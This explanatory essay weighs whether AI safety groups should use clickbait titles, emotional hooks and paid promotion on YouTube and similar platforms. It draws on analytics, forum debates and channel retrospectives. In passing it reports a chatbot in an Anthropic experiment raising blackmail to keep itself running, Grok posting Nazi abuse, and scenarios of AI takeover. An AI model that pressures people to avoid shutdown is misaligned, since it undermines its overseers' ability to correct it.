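# Whether AI safety communicators should use clickbait, emotional hooks and paid promotion

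## What attention-optimized tactics are and why AI safety groups took them up

Attention-optimized tactics are choices of title, image, opening, format or paid placement that a communicator makes mainly to raise views or watch time. Entertainers and advertisers rely on them. Since 2025, a growing number of organisations that warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence have adopted them on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and people who share their concern disagree about whether that is wise. Supporters argue that one successful video can introduce the subject to millions of people who will never read a research paper. Critics fear that the warnings will lose credibility, that the message will be distorted to fit the format, and that political opponents will find the warnings easier to attack.

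The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions, and systemic effects such as job losses. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. The community is most concerned about loss of control, a malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

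Some in the community go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that smarter-than-human systems with the wrong goals will kill everyone, and that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will prevent it. This is the extinction frame, which presents AI chiefly as a threat to human survival. Most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. This disagreement makes it harder to say what counts as clickbait, because a video title saying that AI could kill the viewer would state what MIRI believes but seem exaggerated to many of the researchers the video cites.

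### From persuading elites to making videos

For about a decade, the AI safety community put little effort into reaching the public. According to the Inquirer story, rich donors from the technology industry instead put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions that the risk was real. The money helped bring people into jobs at AI labs, universities, think tanks and the US government. Much of the money and talent came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

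This was a deliberate choice. As Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reconstructs the reasoning, a small group of very able people with enough money and computing power could solve the problem without the public's help, and publicity might set off the race to superintelligence that the field hoped to prevent. The fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start the company.

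The quiet approach also got results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU's 2024 AI Act. By the time it appeared, President Trump had rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the act.

The turn to the public began before those reversals, with print and broadcast. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, commenting on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, says the group began informing the public through news media in 2021. MIRI shifted towards broad public communication in 2023, with a TED talk, an article in TIME and podcast appearances. It reasoned in its 2024 strategy that politicians want to please their constituents, so the more the public calls for regulation, the likelier it becomes.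 MIRI sought a mass audience without deciding to optimize for attention. It did not conclude that it should sell the message harder, and it turned down advice to be more diplomatic, partly because it thinks audiences know when someone is manipulating them.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that advises people on careers, introduced a new YouTube channel after relying for over a decade on newsletters, articles and very long podcasts. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, by Messinger and Floyd, explained that "today's world calls for video". A job advertisement, *Video Operations Associate/Specialist*, added that many people in the group's target audience now use video as their main way both to relax and to learn. 80,000 Hours had also decided that year that AI companies might plausibly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds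 of work, by 2030. That timeline would leave little time for ideas to filter down from experts to voters.

At about the same time, ControlAI, a British nonprofit, began paying established YouTubers, the Frame Fellowship began supporting creators who cover AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, began funding video projects. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told the Washington Post there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Opponents were also spending. Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote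 Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified over 80 influencers whom sponsors had probably paid to push mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers".

### Packaging, content and money

The tactics these groups took up fall into three families, which differ in what they change and in how they can go wrong.

Packaging is everything a viewer meets before deciding to stay: the title, the thumbnail (the small still image that represents the video) and the hook, which is the opening seconds or lines meant to stop the viewer from leaving. Clickbait, in the neutral sense, is any title or thumbnail chosen to draw clicks. It is misleading when it promises something the content does not deliver. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, described a borderline case to an audience in Berkeley. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot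 raised the possibility of blackmail as a way to keep itself running, flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. AI in Context makes dozens of thumbnail variants for each video, most of them after launch, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*.

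Content tactics change the video itself through story, emotion, format and simplification. Messinger and Floyd opened their channel with a narrative about a possible future because they thought explaining why AI might threaten humanity would require trust that new viewers did not yet have. Spartz has moved from industry news to stories of AI takeover, which he said appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion". Simplification can mean just dropping jargon. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the same Berkeley audience that terms such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to outsiders, and that he now opens conversations with strangers by saying that everyone might die. Other creators instead start with harms people can see now or soon. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks about AI mostly through work and jobs. The worry with content tactics is fidelity,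 meaning how much of the intended message, including its qualifications, reaches the audience intact.

Paid promotion buys the views that the other two families of tactics try to attract. Views from advertising or sponsorship are called paid reach, while views from recommendation, search and sharing are called organic reach. A group can run advertisements, sponsor an episode on a channel with an existing audience, or pay creators to make their own work. Even a sponsored video with a sober title and careful content may trouble viewers, who may wonder whose opinion they are hearing.

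### How a title becomes watch time

On YouTube the chain starts with an impression, which YouTube counts when a thumbnail stays on screen for more than a second with at least half of it visible. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead someone to watch. For half of all channels and videos it lies between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, and it naturally falls when a video reaches the home page and a wider public. Retention is the share of the video that the average viewer then watches. Multiplied together, these give the total in viewer minutes, one viewer minute being one minute of video watched by one person:

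viewer minutes = impressions × click-through rate × video length × retention

The number of impressions depends in turn on how viewers respond. YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* lists the signals in order: whether people choose the video, ignore it or mark it "not interested"; how long they watch, in minutes and as a percentage; and whether they like it and rate it well in surveys. The system compares each video with everything else the viewer might watch, so a video that does well on these signals can still get few impressions if its rivals do better. This matters a great deal for a new channel, because recommendations account for more viewing on YouTube than subscriptions or search do.

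YouTube once relied more heavily on clicks to rank videos. In a 2021 post on the company blog, its head of engineering explained why that changed. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match would click one promising thumbnail after another and find only a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, yet each click counted in favour of the video. YouTube therefore added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later added surveys and counted only the viewing of videos that people rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", using a statistical model to predict ratings for people who did not respond. A 2016 technical paper, quoted in Tubefilter (2017), describes the ranking score as generally a simple function of "expected watch time per impression" and notes that ranking by clicks tends to favour deceptive videos that viewers abandon partway.

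YouTube's testing tool for creators, *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, follows the same logic. It shows up to three versions to comparable groups of viewers at the same time, for up to two weeks, and picks the one with the most watch time, even if another drew more clicks. The tool does not cover Shorts, YouTube's clips of up to three minutes. In a scrolling feed of such clips, the hook largely serves the purpose that a thumbnail serves for a long-form video (roughly ten minutes or more).

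An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a misleading title. A 30-minute video gets one million impressions. With a plain title, 4% of impressions become views, and the average viewer watches 30% of the video, or nine minutes. A sharper title that promises something the video does not contain doubles the click rate to 8% but halves retention to 15%.

| | Plain title | Sharper title that misleads | Sharper title that fits the video |
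|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Click-through rate | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Views | 40,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Retention | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Minutes per view | 9 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Viewer minutes | 360,000 | 360,000 | 600,000 |

The misleading title doubles the view count but leaves watch time per impression at 0.36 minutes, so ranking by that measure would not get the video shown to more people. If disappointed viewers also give it poor ratings, it may do worse than the version with the plain title. These figures are invented but plausible. Both click-through rates are within YouTube's usual range, and nine minutes a view is close to the average for the first AI in Context video. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million watch hours for that video, or about nine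 and a half minutes a view.

The real disagreement is over the last column, where the sharper title is alarming but describes the video accurately. Some of the extra viewers will be less interested than the original ones, so retention falls to 25%, but the total still rises by two thirds. It would rise with any retention above 15%. These figures give no reason to avoid a frightening title on a frightening video, and YouTube's tests will favour that title if people keep watching.

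Watch time and surveys also don't measure whether a video is true. YouTube acknowledges that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, the company also uses human evaluators, whose judgements train the system to promote authoritative videos and demote misinformation. This works against plain falsehoods but is poorly suited to speculative claims about future AI on which qualified people disagree, so in this field the responsibility for accuracy rests almost entirely with whoever makes the video.

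### What the disagreement is about

Whether AI safety communicators should use these tactics is several questions, though people often argue about them as one. Someone can approve of testing thumbnails but object to paying influencers, or accept paid sponsorship but dislike stories written to frighten people.

The effect of these tactics also depends on who uses them and which audience they need. MIRI wants officials to know it as an organisation of "straight shooters", so a single title that overpromises could damage its reputation more than an entertainer's. 80,000 Hours hopes that some viewers will change careers, so a few thousand people who watch to the end may matter more to it than a million who leave after a minute. A campaign to pressure legislators needs a great many voters to care about AI, and most of them will never watch a half-hour video about it.

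The hardest problem is that a channel keeps the views its title brings in, while any loss of trust spreads to everyone the public associates with the cause. Political committees backed by Meta and OpenAI already call the whole community "doomers", without distinguishing lab researchers from YouTubers. The commentator Anton Leicht, who opposes a popular movement for AI safety, considers the field's expert credibility one of its strongest assets and fears that a badly run campaign could ruin it. But avoiding attention-optimized tactics also harms people who might have wanted the warning and never came across it.

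## The arguments for and against

The simplest argument for attention-optimized tactics rests on the public's lack of awareness of AI risk and on the prospect of short AI timelines, which led 80,000 Hours to move onto YouTube. If the public is unaware, timelines are short, and legislators follow voters, then books and seminars are too slow, and people who want the public to act in time should use whatever spreads fastest.

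Nate Soares of MIRI adds in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that audiences are more ready to hear the warning than the people giving it think. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that the real worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares had also been collecting endorsements for a book he wrote with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement.

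Seven people is a small sample, and Soares admits that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. His evidence also suggests only that serious people will listen to a blunt warning, which doesn't require clickbait. The stronger argument for mass outreach is that some members of Congress praised the book in private but none would do so in public. More vocal voters might make it politically safer for them to speak.

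The best reply to the argument from urgency is that first impressions matter. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* includes an "awareness/inclination" model, devised by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which tracks how much people know about a set of ideas and how favourably they feel towards them. Raising awareness without raising inclination can win some quick converts but shrink the number of people who might ever come round. A short deadline weakens this objection, because converts lost in 2040 matter less if the decisive years come before then. But it also leaves less time to repair a bad first impression.

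John Sherman started the For Humanity podcast after a TIME article by Yudkowsky convinced him that AI was dangerous. On its twenty-fourth episode, he accused EAs and rationalists of failing by their own standards. Rationalists, the community around the web forum LessWrong, try to reason more accurately and value "instrumental rationality", or skill at achieving one's goals. Sherman complained that people who thought everyone might die were refusing to use ordinary marketing in order to keep their thinking pure.

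This is mostly fair as history, since the field spent a decade courting elites. The LessWrong member who brought the episode to the forum answered that a place where people explain instead of persuading is rare and worth protecting, and that nothing stops members from founding campaign groups elsewhere. The member granted that the forum's maxim, "Aim to explain, not persuade", also seems to rule out some of the groundwork for collective action. The member therefore accepts that someone should do the marketing, and disputes only who should do it and where.

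### What survives the retelling

The standard objection about distortion comes from Kerry Vaughan, then at CEA. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) compared spreading an idea to the children's game of whispering a message down a line, and noted that some channels distort the message more than others. Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it has room for, how much nuance it can give them, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker can learn from mistakes. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while a heated political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

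The main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. The philosopher Will MacAskill had published a 15-page paper on it that weighed considerations such as who would take the job otherwise. Newspapers turned this into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan concluded that EA should put less effort into mass media and more into books, podcasts and events where people meet.

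The model gives a mixed result for YouTube. A half-hour video has room for several ideas and a fair amount of nuance, certainly more than a newspaper headline, but the feedback is poor. Creators learn a great deal about whether people keep watching and almost nothing about what they understood. If viewers tend to leave during the sentence that contains the qualification, a creator who follows the data will cut that sentence.

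Vaughan later qualified the argument, saying that all ideas get distorted in the retelling, but some misunderstandings do much more harm than others, and effective giving seemed fairly safe to spread. AI risk falls somewhere between the ideas that are safe to spread and those that are not. Someone who takes away only that companies are building very powerful systems they do not know how to control has grasped the main point without MacAskill's fifteen pages, but someone who concludes that today's chatbots are plotting murder has learned something false, and may dismiss the whole subject on finding out.

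A second reply is that silence doesn't keep a message intact, because other people will talk about it anyway. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner with more than six years' experience of using social media for political and social causes, accepts the fidelity model but rejects the conclusion that EA organisations should stay off social media. The campaigner compares the situation to someone hearing about you from a mutual acquaintance and forming a picture of "almost you". If that picture is bad enough, they may never bother to meet you. Likewise, if an organisation posts nothing, people will get their picture of it from strangers, some of them hostile.

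This is a good argument for having an account but a weaker one for optimising it for reach, since an accurate and slightly dull account also puts the organisation's position on record. But a dull account may reach nobody, and pro-industry political committees will then fill the vacuum.

### Tools that work equally well for anyone

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raised a different problem in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He was answering writers who thought stories and emotional appeals might persuade voters where facts had failed. Alexander called these symmetric weapons because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. A health agency can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer. A tobacco company can film an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded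 research. If both hire good film-makers, viewers can't tell who is right about smoking from which film moved them more.

Logical debate, by contrast, is an asymmetric weapon. In good conditions, it favours the side that is right, because that side will have better evidence and more experts. A movement that relies on rhetoric can still win, but only "by coincidence", because it happened to have better speakers.

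Anyone in the AI debate can use these tactics, but they arguably favor the side with more money, which can test more titles, hire more creators and buy more advertising. If AI safety groups help turn the debate into a contest of budgets, they will be competing with some of the richest companies in the world.

Alexander thought people should use symmetric weapons, if only because the other side will, but should not mistake them for a long-term solution. He conceded that debate persuades people one at a time and is too slow "for a world that needs more wisdom now". People with short timelines can therefore accept his analysis and still buy advertisements.

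Another reply, which he did not consider, is that a symmetric tool such as a thumbnail can bring viewers to an asymmetric one, like thirty minutes of checkable argument. This reply holds only if the video does argue its case and doesn't just go on frightening people.

### Which titles are dishonest

Some critics object to the tactics however well they work. DaystarEld's *Clickbait Soapboxing* (2024) responds to a Twitter user who admitted to stating things boldly and provocatively to start discussion, and leaving the caveats for the replies. DaystarEld argues that this damages readers' trust. When the writer retreats to a milder claim, readers are left wondering whether he has changed his mind or is backing away from criticism, whether he would care if he misinformed people, and whether he would do it on purpose for more followers. Few people read the replies, so the bold version is the one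 that spreads. DaystarEld was not very confident about this and said he likes many people who write this way.

The commenters soon began arguing about what counts as clickbait. Kabir Kumar included any title that a writer chooses mainly to attract readers, even an accurate one, and said LessWrong's most popular posts were guilty of it, citing "My Clients, The Liars" and "Acting Wholesomely". Other members were baffled, and one thought the forum's titles were bland if anything. MondSemmel objected to titles like "9 Easy Tips to Win At Life" because the article never delivers what the title promises, but thought that a title that makes a good article sound interesting helps the reader.

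Another commenter, Ben, pointed out that a title, unlike a provocative tweet, has a text underneath it. If readers challenge a headline, the blogger can point to the paragraph that deals with their objection, whereas a tweeter can only say that he did not mean it literally. This favours long-form video over clips, provided that viewers watch as far as the answer. Shankar Sivarajan instead judged honesty by the belief the speaker tries to create. He considered a technically true statement a lie if it is meant to mislead, and an imprecise one honest if it conveys what the speaker really thinks.

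Kumar is right that clickbait is everywhere if the word is defined neutrally, but then calling something clickbait is not in itself a criticism. MondSemmel identifies a real fault in titles that the content does not support, and Sivarajan identifies another in titles that the speaker does not believe.

The honesty objection also applies to warnings that people have toned down. MIRI criticises the campaign for SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to state the danger of extinction openly. They did not, and politicians saw the bill as an attempt by established firms to burden their competitors. Soares thinks this reading was reasonable, because people who truly expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners can tell when something is "fishy". A friend of his who helped to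 draft the bill thought instead that it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have escaped the governor's veto. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

His call for courage also applies only to the content of the message, and he accepts that an arrogant or overconfident tone can cause a backlash. His advice does not support a title that claims more than its author believes.

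### Feeding the race and changing the movement

Warnings about a powerful technology also advertise it. Transformer's *Book Review* says Yudkowsky's early warnings proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating", and gives the example of a young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. The worry is that ambitious people act on the claim that AI will be enormously powerful rather than the claim that it may be uncontrollable.

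Governments can react in the same way. Soares recounts that Vice President J.D. Vance, shortly after reading the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, was asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI. Some of Soares's friends thought the warning had only made Vance more determined to race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem.

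For companies, this worry was much stronger in 2014 than it is now. The leading labs no longer need publicity to convince investors and engineers that AI is important. The quiet approach also did not prevent the race. Raemon (2025) writes in *The title is reasonable* that Yudkowsky and Soares toned themselves down for about eight years at other people's request, and that, in their view, this led to OpenAI co-opting EA and setting off a race. The people most likely to found a lab were reading the essays and attending the conferences that the quiet approach favoured. Most of a mass audience will never work in AI, so extra publicity probably adds little to the race through recruitment. The worry still applies to channels aimed at talented young people choosing a career, and to warnings that dwell on which country will build advanced AI first.

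The tactics might also change the people who use them. Product designers increase growth by removing whatever makes users stop and think, but careful reasoning about risk consists largely of stopping to think. A group that keeps looking for the most gripping version of a claim may come to believe that version. DaystarEld avoids Twitter partly for this reason, arguing that thoughtful people become a little less thoughtful when they adapt to it to reach an audience. New members can also change a group. People drawn in by an inflammatory post may want to argue more than they want to help, and researchers can lose hours correcting them.

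Dividing the work partly addresses the concern that these methods distort thinking. Specialist communicators can make the videos while researchers keep their own forums and standards. This works only if the researchers keep criticising the communicators, which is hard when the communicators are on their side and succeeding. Toning a message down can also distort thinking. Raemon believes that the bias towards "normalcy", the feeling that things will be all right and need no drastic change, has so far been the worse of the two distortions. People who never state their real view aloud may also stop examining it.

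### A chatbot's number and a book's title

An example of that missing criticism came up on LessWrong, over a 16-minute video narrated in the voice of the actor Stephen Fry, with a "70% risk of killing us all" in its title. The number came from chatbots. On-screen text attributed a 70% chance of extinction to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and the narration suggested that leading researchers' work had probably gone into "the AI's risk calculations".

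One commenter objected that this badly misrepresents how such systems work. A chatbot asked for a probability writes a plausible answer, and the wording of the question can change that answer. One of the makers' recorded prompts asked for a more entertaining, blunter and shorter reply. A newer model put the chance of extinction at 40 to 50%. When the makers pressed it for total honesty and realism, it put humanity's odds of surviving at only 30 to 40%, which implies a 60 to 70% chance of extinction, about twenty points higher than its first estimate. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a median answer of 5%.

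The rest of the video was better than its title. One commenter had expected many errors but found only one plainly false statement, about OpenAI breaking a promise on military work. Another thought it the best introduction for lay people so far. The critic also objected to LessWrong's response, because the earlier comments had all been favourable and the critic thought the forum would have harshly criticised an equally slanted video arguing that AI was safe.

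Yudkowsky and Soares titled their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. Hardly anyone doubted that they meant the title, but people still objected to it. Raemon grouped the objections into claims that the title exaggerates, that Yudkowsky and Soares are wildly overconfident and will damage everyone's credibility, and that the most extreme view will become the most visible. Raemon rejected the charge of exaggeration, because their years of consistent writing show that they believe the title literally, and sympathized most with the complaint about visibility. Raemon's own estimates were about 60% that everyone would die and 80% that the result would be an irrecoverable catastrophe.

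*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the book's title by comparing it to a warning to a friend who is about to drink poison. You would shout "Don't drink that! You'll die!" without stopping to mention that a brilliant doctor might save them. According to the page, the title does not express "complete certitude". *Book Review*, a favourable review on LessWrong, would add "probably" before "dies".

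The more serious criticism is that the "it" in the book's title hides conditions. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, was sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone, but objected that the book switches between this and the unconditional claim that superintelligence will kill everyone. By the time anyone can build superintelligence, researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AI and many chances to reduce the danger, and the book hardly explains why that would not help. He still recommended the book to general readers. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is harsher, arguing that the title leads readers to expect evidence but the book gives them parables and vague theory.

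Two tests separate these cases. The first is whether the speaker would make the headline's claim in the same words in private, and the second is whether the content gives the kind of support the headline implies. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly pass the first. On the second, they give a long argument that many informed readers find inadequate, so to those readers the title is an overclaim, but it is not a trick. The video fails the second test whatever its makers believed, because a chatbot's answer to a leading prompt is not a risk estimate. The same number would have been alarming and honest if a named researcher who really put the risk at 70% had said so in the video.

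A sincere title can still do harm. In the discussion under Raemon's post, the AI researcher Neel Nanda called the book's confidence unreasonable. He thought a claim of more than 20% would be easy to defend and strong enough to support many of the same conclusions, while a claim of around 98% gives thoughtful readers an easy reason to disengage. He still expected the book to do more good than harm. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, listed harms to allies: informed readers who spot one weak argument dismiss the others, staff at AI companies become hostile, and people who agree with much of the book must keep explaining which parts they reject. One commenter wrote IABI instead of the usual abbreviation, IABIED, to avoid affirming the last two words.

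Raemon answered that movements often benefit from an extreme wing. A moderate can point to Yudkowsky's demand for a complete shutdown and offer serious international coordination as the reasonable alternative. This is plausible, but Raemon gives no evidence that it works for AI, and it can only work if officials can tell the two wings apart. Yudkowsky accepted the risk of putting people off. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he told Albergotti, who reports that a New York Times reviewer compared the book to spending time with "the most annoying students you met in college".

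### A break-even condition

Most of these arguments concern four quantities, and it helps to put them in one expression. What follows is this reference's own device, and none of the writers above uses it. Let R be the number of people a message reaches, F its fidelity on a scale from 0 to 1, and T the trust it earns, meaning how far those people believe it and are willing to act on it. T is at most 1, and falls below zero if the message puts people off. An attention-optimized tactic pays when

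gain in (R × F × T) > credibility cost to other communicators

Take the three titles from the earlier YouTube example, with invented values for fidelity and trust.

| | R | F | T | R × F × T | Change from plain title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain title | 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12,000 | |
| Sharper title that fits the video | 80,000 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 21,600 | +9,600 |
| Sharper title that misleads | 80,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7,200 | −4,800 |

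The misleading title does worse than the plain one even before counting the harm to others. The accurate sharp title gains 9,600, so it is worth using only if it does less than that much harm to everybody else. Suppose that other AI safety communicators together reach a million people, with fidelity of 0.6. Each percentage point of trust they lose then reduces their total by 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 6,000. The sharp title therefore does more good than harm if it lowers trust in them by less than 1.6 points.

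A misleading video can reach far more people and still do no better than the plain title, because a larger audience also means more people who feel cheated. With 400,000 viewers it would score 36,000, which is 24,000 more than the plain title. If every 100,000 viewers lower trust in other communicators by one point, the loss is also 24,000 and the video only breaks even. If they lower it by one and a half points, each additional viewer does as much harm as good, and the video can't match the plain title at any audience size. The awareness/inclination worry is the case where T is negative, so that extra reach does harm in itself.

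Channels' own analytics can measure R fairly precisely, but measuring F requires comprehension tests that ask viewers a day later what the video claimed and how certain its makers were. The best evidence for T would come from experiments, including the controlled studies of clickbait and trust, that show people different headlines at random and then measure belief and willingness to act. The loss of credibility affects people outside the channel, so researchers would have to look for it in repeated surveys of how voters, officials and AI scientists regard AI safety groups before and after a conspicuous campaign, and in which videos and titles political opponents quote.

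## What channels found when they tested titles, thumbnails and stories

80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context and Drew Spartz's channel Species each published a video in 2025 that got about ten million views. Both teams have publicly explained why they think their videos did so well. They know their own numbers best, though people who have just had a hit tend to credit their most recent choices.

### Two long videos and what they cost

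AI in Context launched in the summer of 2025 with *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a dramatized version of the scenario *AI 2027*. In October it released *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had started posting Nazi abuse on Twitter and calling itself MechaHitler. Messinger, who started the channel with its presenter, Aric Floyd, published these figures in December 2025 (her table misprints the year as 2024).

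| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Production time | about 9 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Retention | 29% | 35% |
| Likes | 363,000 | 156,000 |
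| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

Staff time accounts for about $110,000 of each total, or roughly $240 an hour, so the totals depend heavily on how 80,000 Hours values its employees' time. The MechaHitler video cost more mainly because the team filmed it in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought more props, some of which Messinger thought unnecessary. Before launch, the team expected the AI 2027 video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it got nearly 9 million.

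It is unclear whether people watched the MechaHitler video for longer than the AI 2027 video. Dividing watch hours by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for both. Mihkel Viires, a reader of the retrospective, put the averages at about 10 minutes for AI 2027 and 13.5 for MechaHitler, which is roughly what the videos' retention figures and lengths would imply. Messinger does not explain the four-minute gap between the two MechaHitler figures.

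It is also hard to know what to compare these numbers with. Messinger took her benchmarks from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which said 40 to 50% was solid retention for a long video. Both videos did badly by that standard, but she thought it was far too high. Two earlier 80,000 Hours videos, on AI and on biosecurity, had retention of 23% and 35%.

### Why the AI 2027 video spread

Messinger gives more than a dozen reasons for the video's success. They include a cinematic look that stood out on YouTube, a story that people wanted to finish, a strong hook, an emotional ending, a charming presenter who understood the subject, and serious researchers cited on screen. 80,000 Hours also promoted the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. The team also kept changing the title and thumbnail, which she calls crucial.

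The evidence is strongest for the choice of topic, because the team could look at other channels as well as its own. A BBC World Service video about AI 2027 was an unusual success for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average. Three channels with different presenters, budgets and thumbnails all did well with the same story, so the story itself was probably responsible for much of their success. However, Messinger would have been less likely to notice videos about AI 2027 that flopped.

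When the MechaHitler video came out, Messinger and Floyd (2025) wrote in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* that they wanted to test whether production value matters, whether story matters, and whether 35 to 40 minutes is a good length. They expected far fewer views than the AI 2027 video had got, and planned to take a good result as a sign that they had some idea how to make a successful video.

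The MechaHitler video's 2.7 million views make pure luck an unlikely explanation for the channel's success. But the video combined high production value, a story and the intended length, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, the team would have had to make a low-budget video about the same incident, or a short one, or one that explained it without telling a story, and few channels would spend two months on a video they expect to do worse.

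Hank Green, an author and one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Messinger could see no clear effect on views, though many new subscribers mentioned him. She also came to think that upload frequency and subscriber numbers mattered less than the topic, the visuals and the presenter.

A colleague told a commenter that the team had censored hurtful words and avoided exaggerating or sensationalizing the story, because they worried that YouTube would otherwise limit the video's reach.

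### A story without an argument

Matt Reardon's main objection to the AI 2027 video, as Messinger summarises it, is that the video makes no argument. This weakens the defence that clickable thumbnails lead people to reasoning they can check. If the video is only a story, it shows viewers vividly what might happen but gives them little help in judging whether it will. Reardon thought the MechaHitler video was better. It covered a real event, which sceptical viewers could look up.

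The team had opened with a story because it thought an explanation would demand more trust. A commenter on the channel's launch announcement had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract model with stated assumptions. Both may be right, since people need much less trust to enjoy a story than to believe it. The team's figures only measure whether people kept watching.

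Some commenters called the AI 2027 video too speculative, too ready to believe in rapid progress, and too focused on rivalry between the United States and China. Both that video and the MechaHitler video drew accusations of fear-mongering. Other commenters said the MechaHitler video was too soft or too hard on Musk. Messinger took the balance between those two complaints as a good sign, and noted that very few people seemed angry.

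She does not say how common any of these complaints were. Of the people who rated the AI 2027 video, 97.3% liked it, which is a very good score. But likes equal only about 4% of views, and someone who found the video alarmist and left after a minute probably didn't rate it.

The channel's next video, published in March 2026, partly met Reardon's objection. In its launch post, *New Video*, the team said it had been "circling around" its central message and wanted to make a complete argument for worrying about loss of control at least once. It took the argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, interviewed Soares for five hours, and spoke to people with other views, including a US congressman and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump. Floyd also explained where the team disagreed with the book.

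Adding an argument did not guarantee that viewers would follow it, and analytics would not show whether they had. One reader of the launch post thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it. Another liked the video but could not work out why the fictional AI behaved as it did in the section on extinction.

### Dozens of thumbnails, six hours at a time

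In May 2026, 80,000 Hours described how it tests thumbnails. The team launches a video with a few thumbnails it likes and compares them using YouTube's testing tool. If a thumbnail or the whole video is doing well, the team makes more thumbnails similar to what has worked. If views are low or no thumbnail stands out, it tries something more different. It also changes titles, usually at another time so that it can tell which change had the effect. For the first few days, someone checks the numbers almost continuously.

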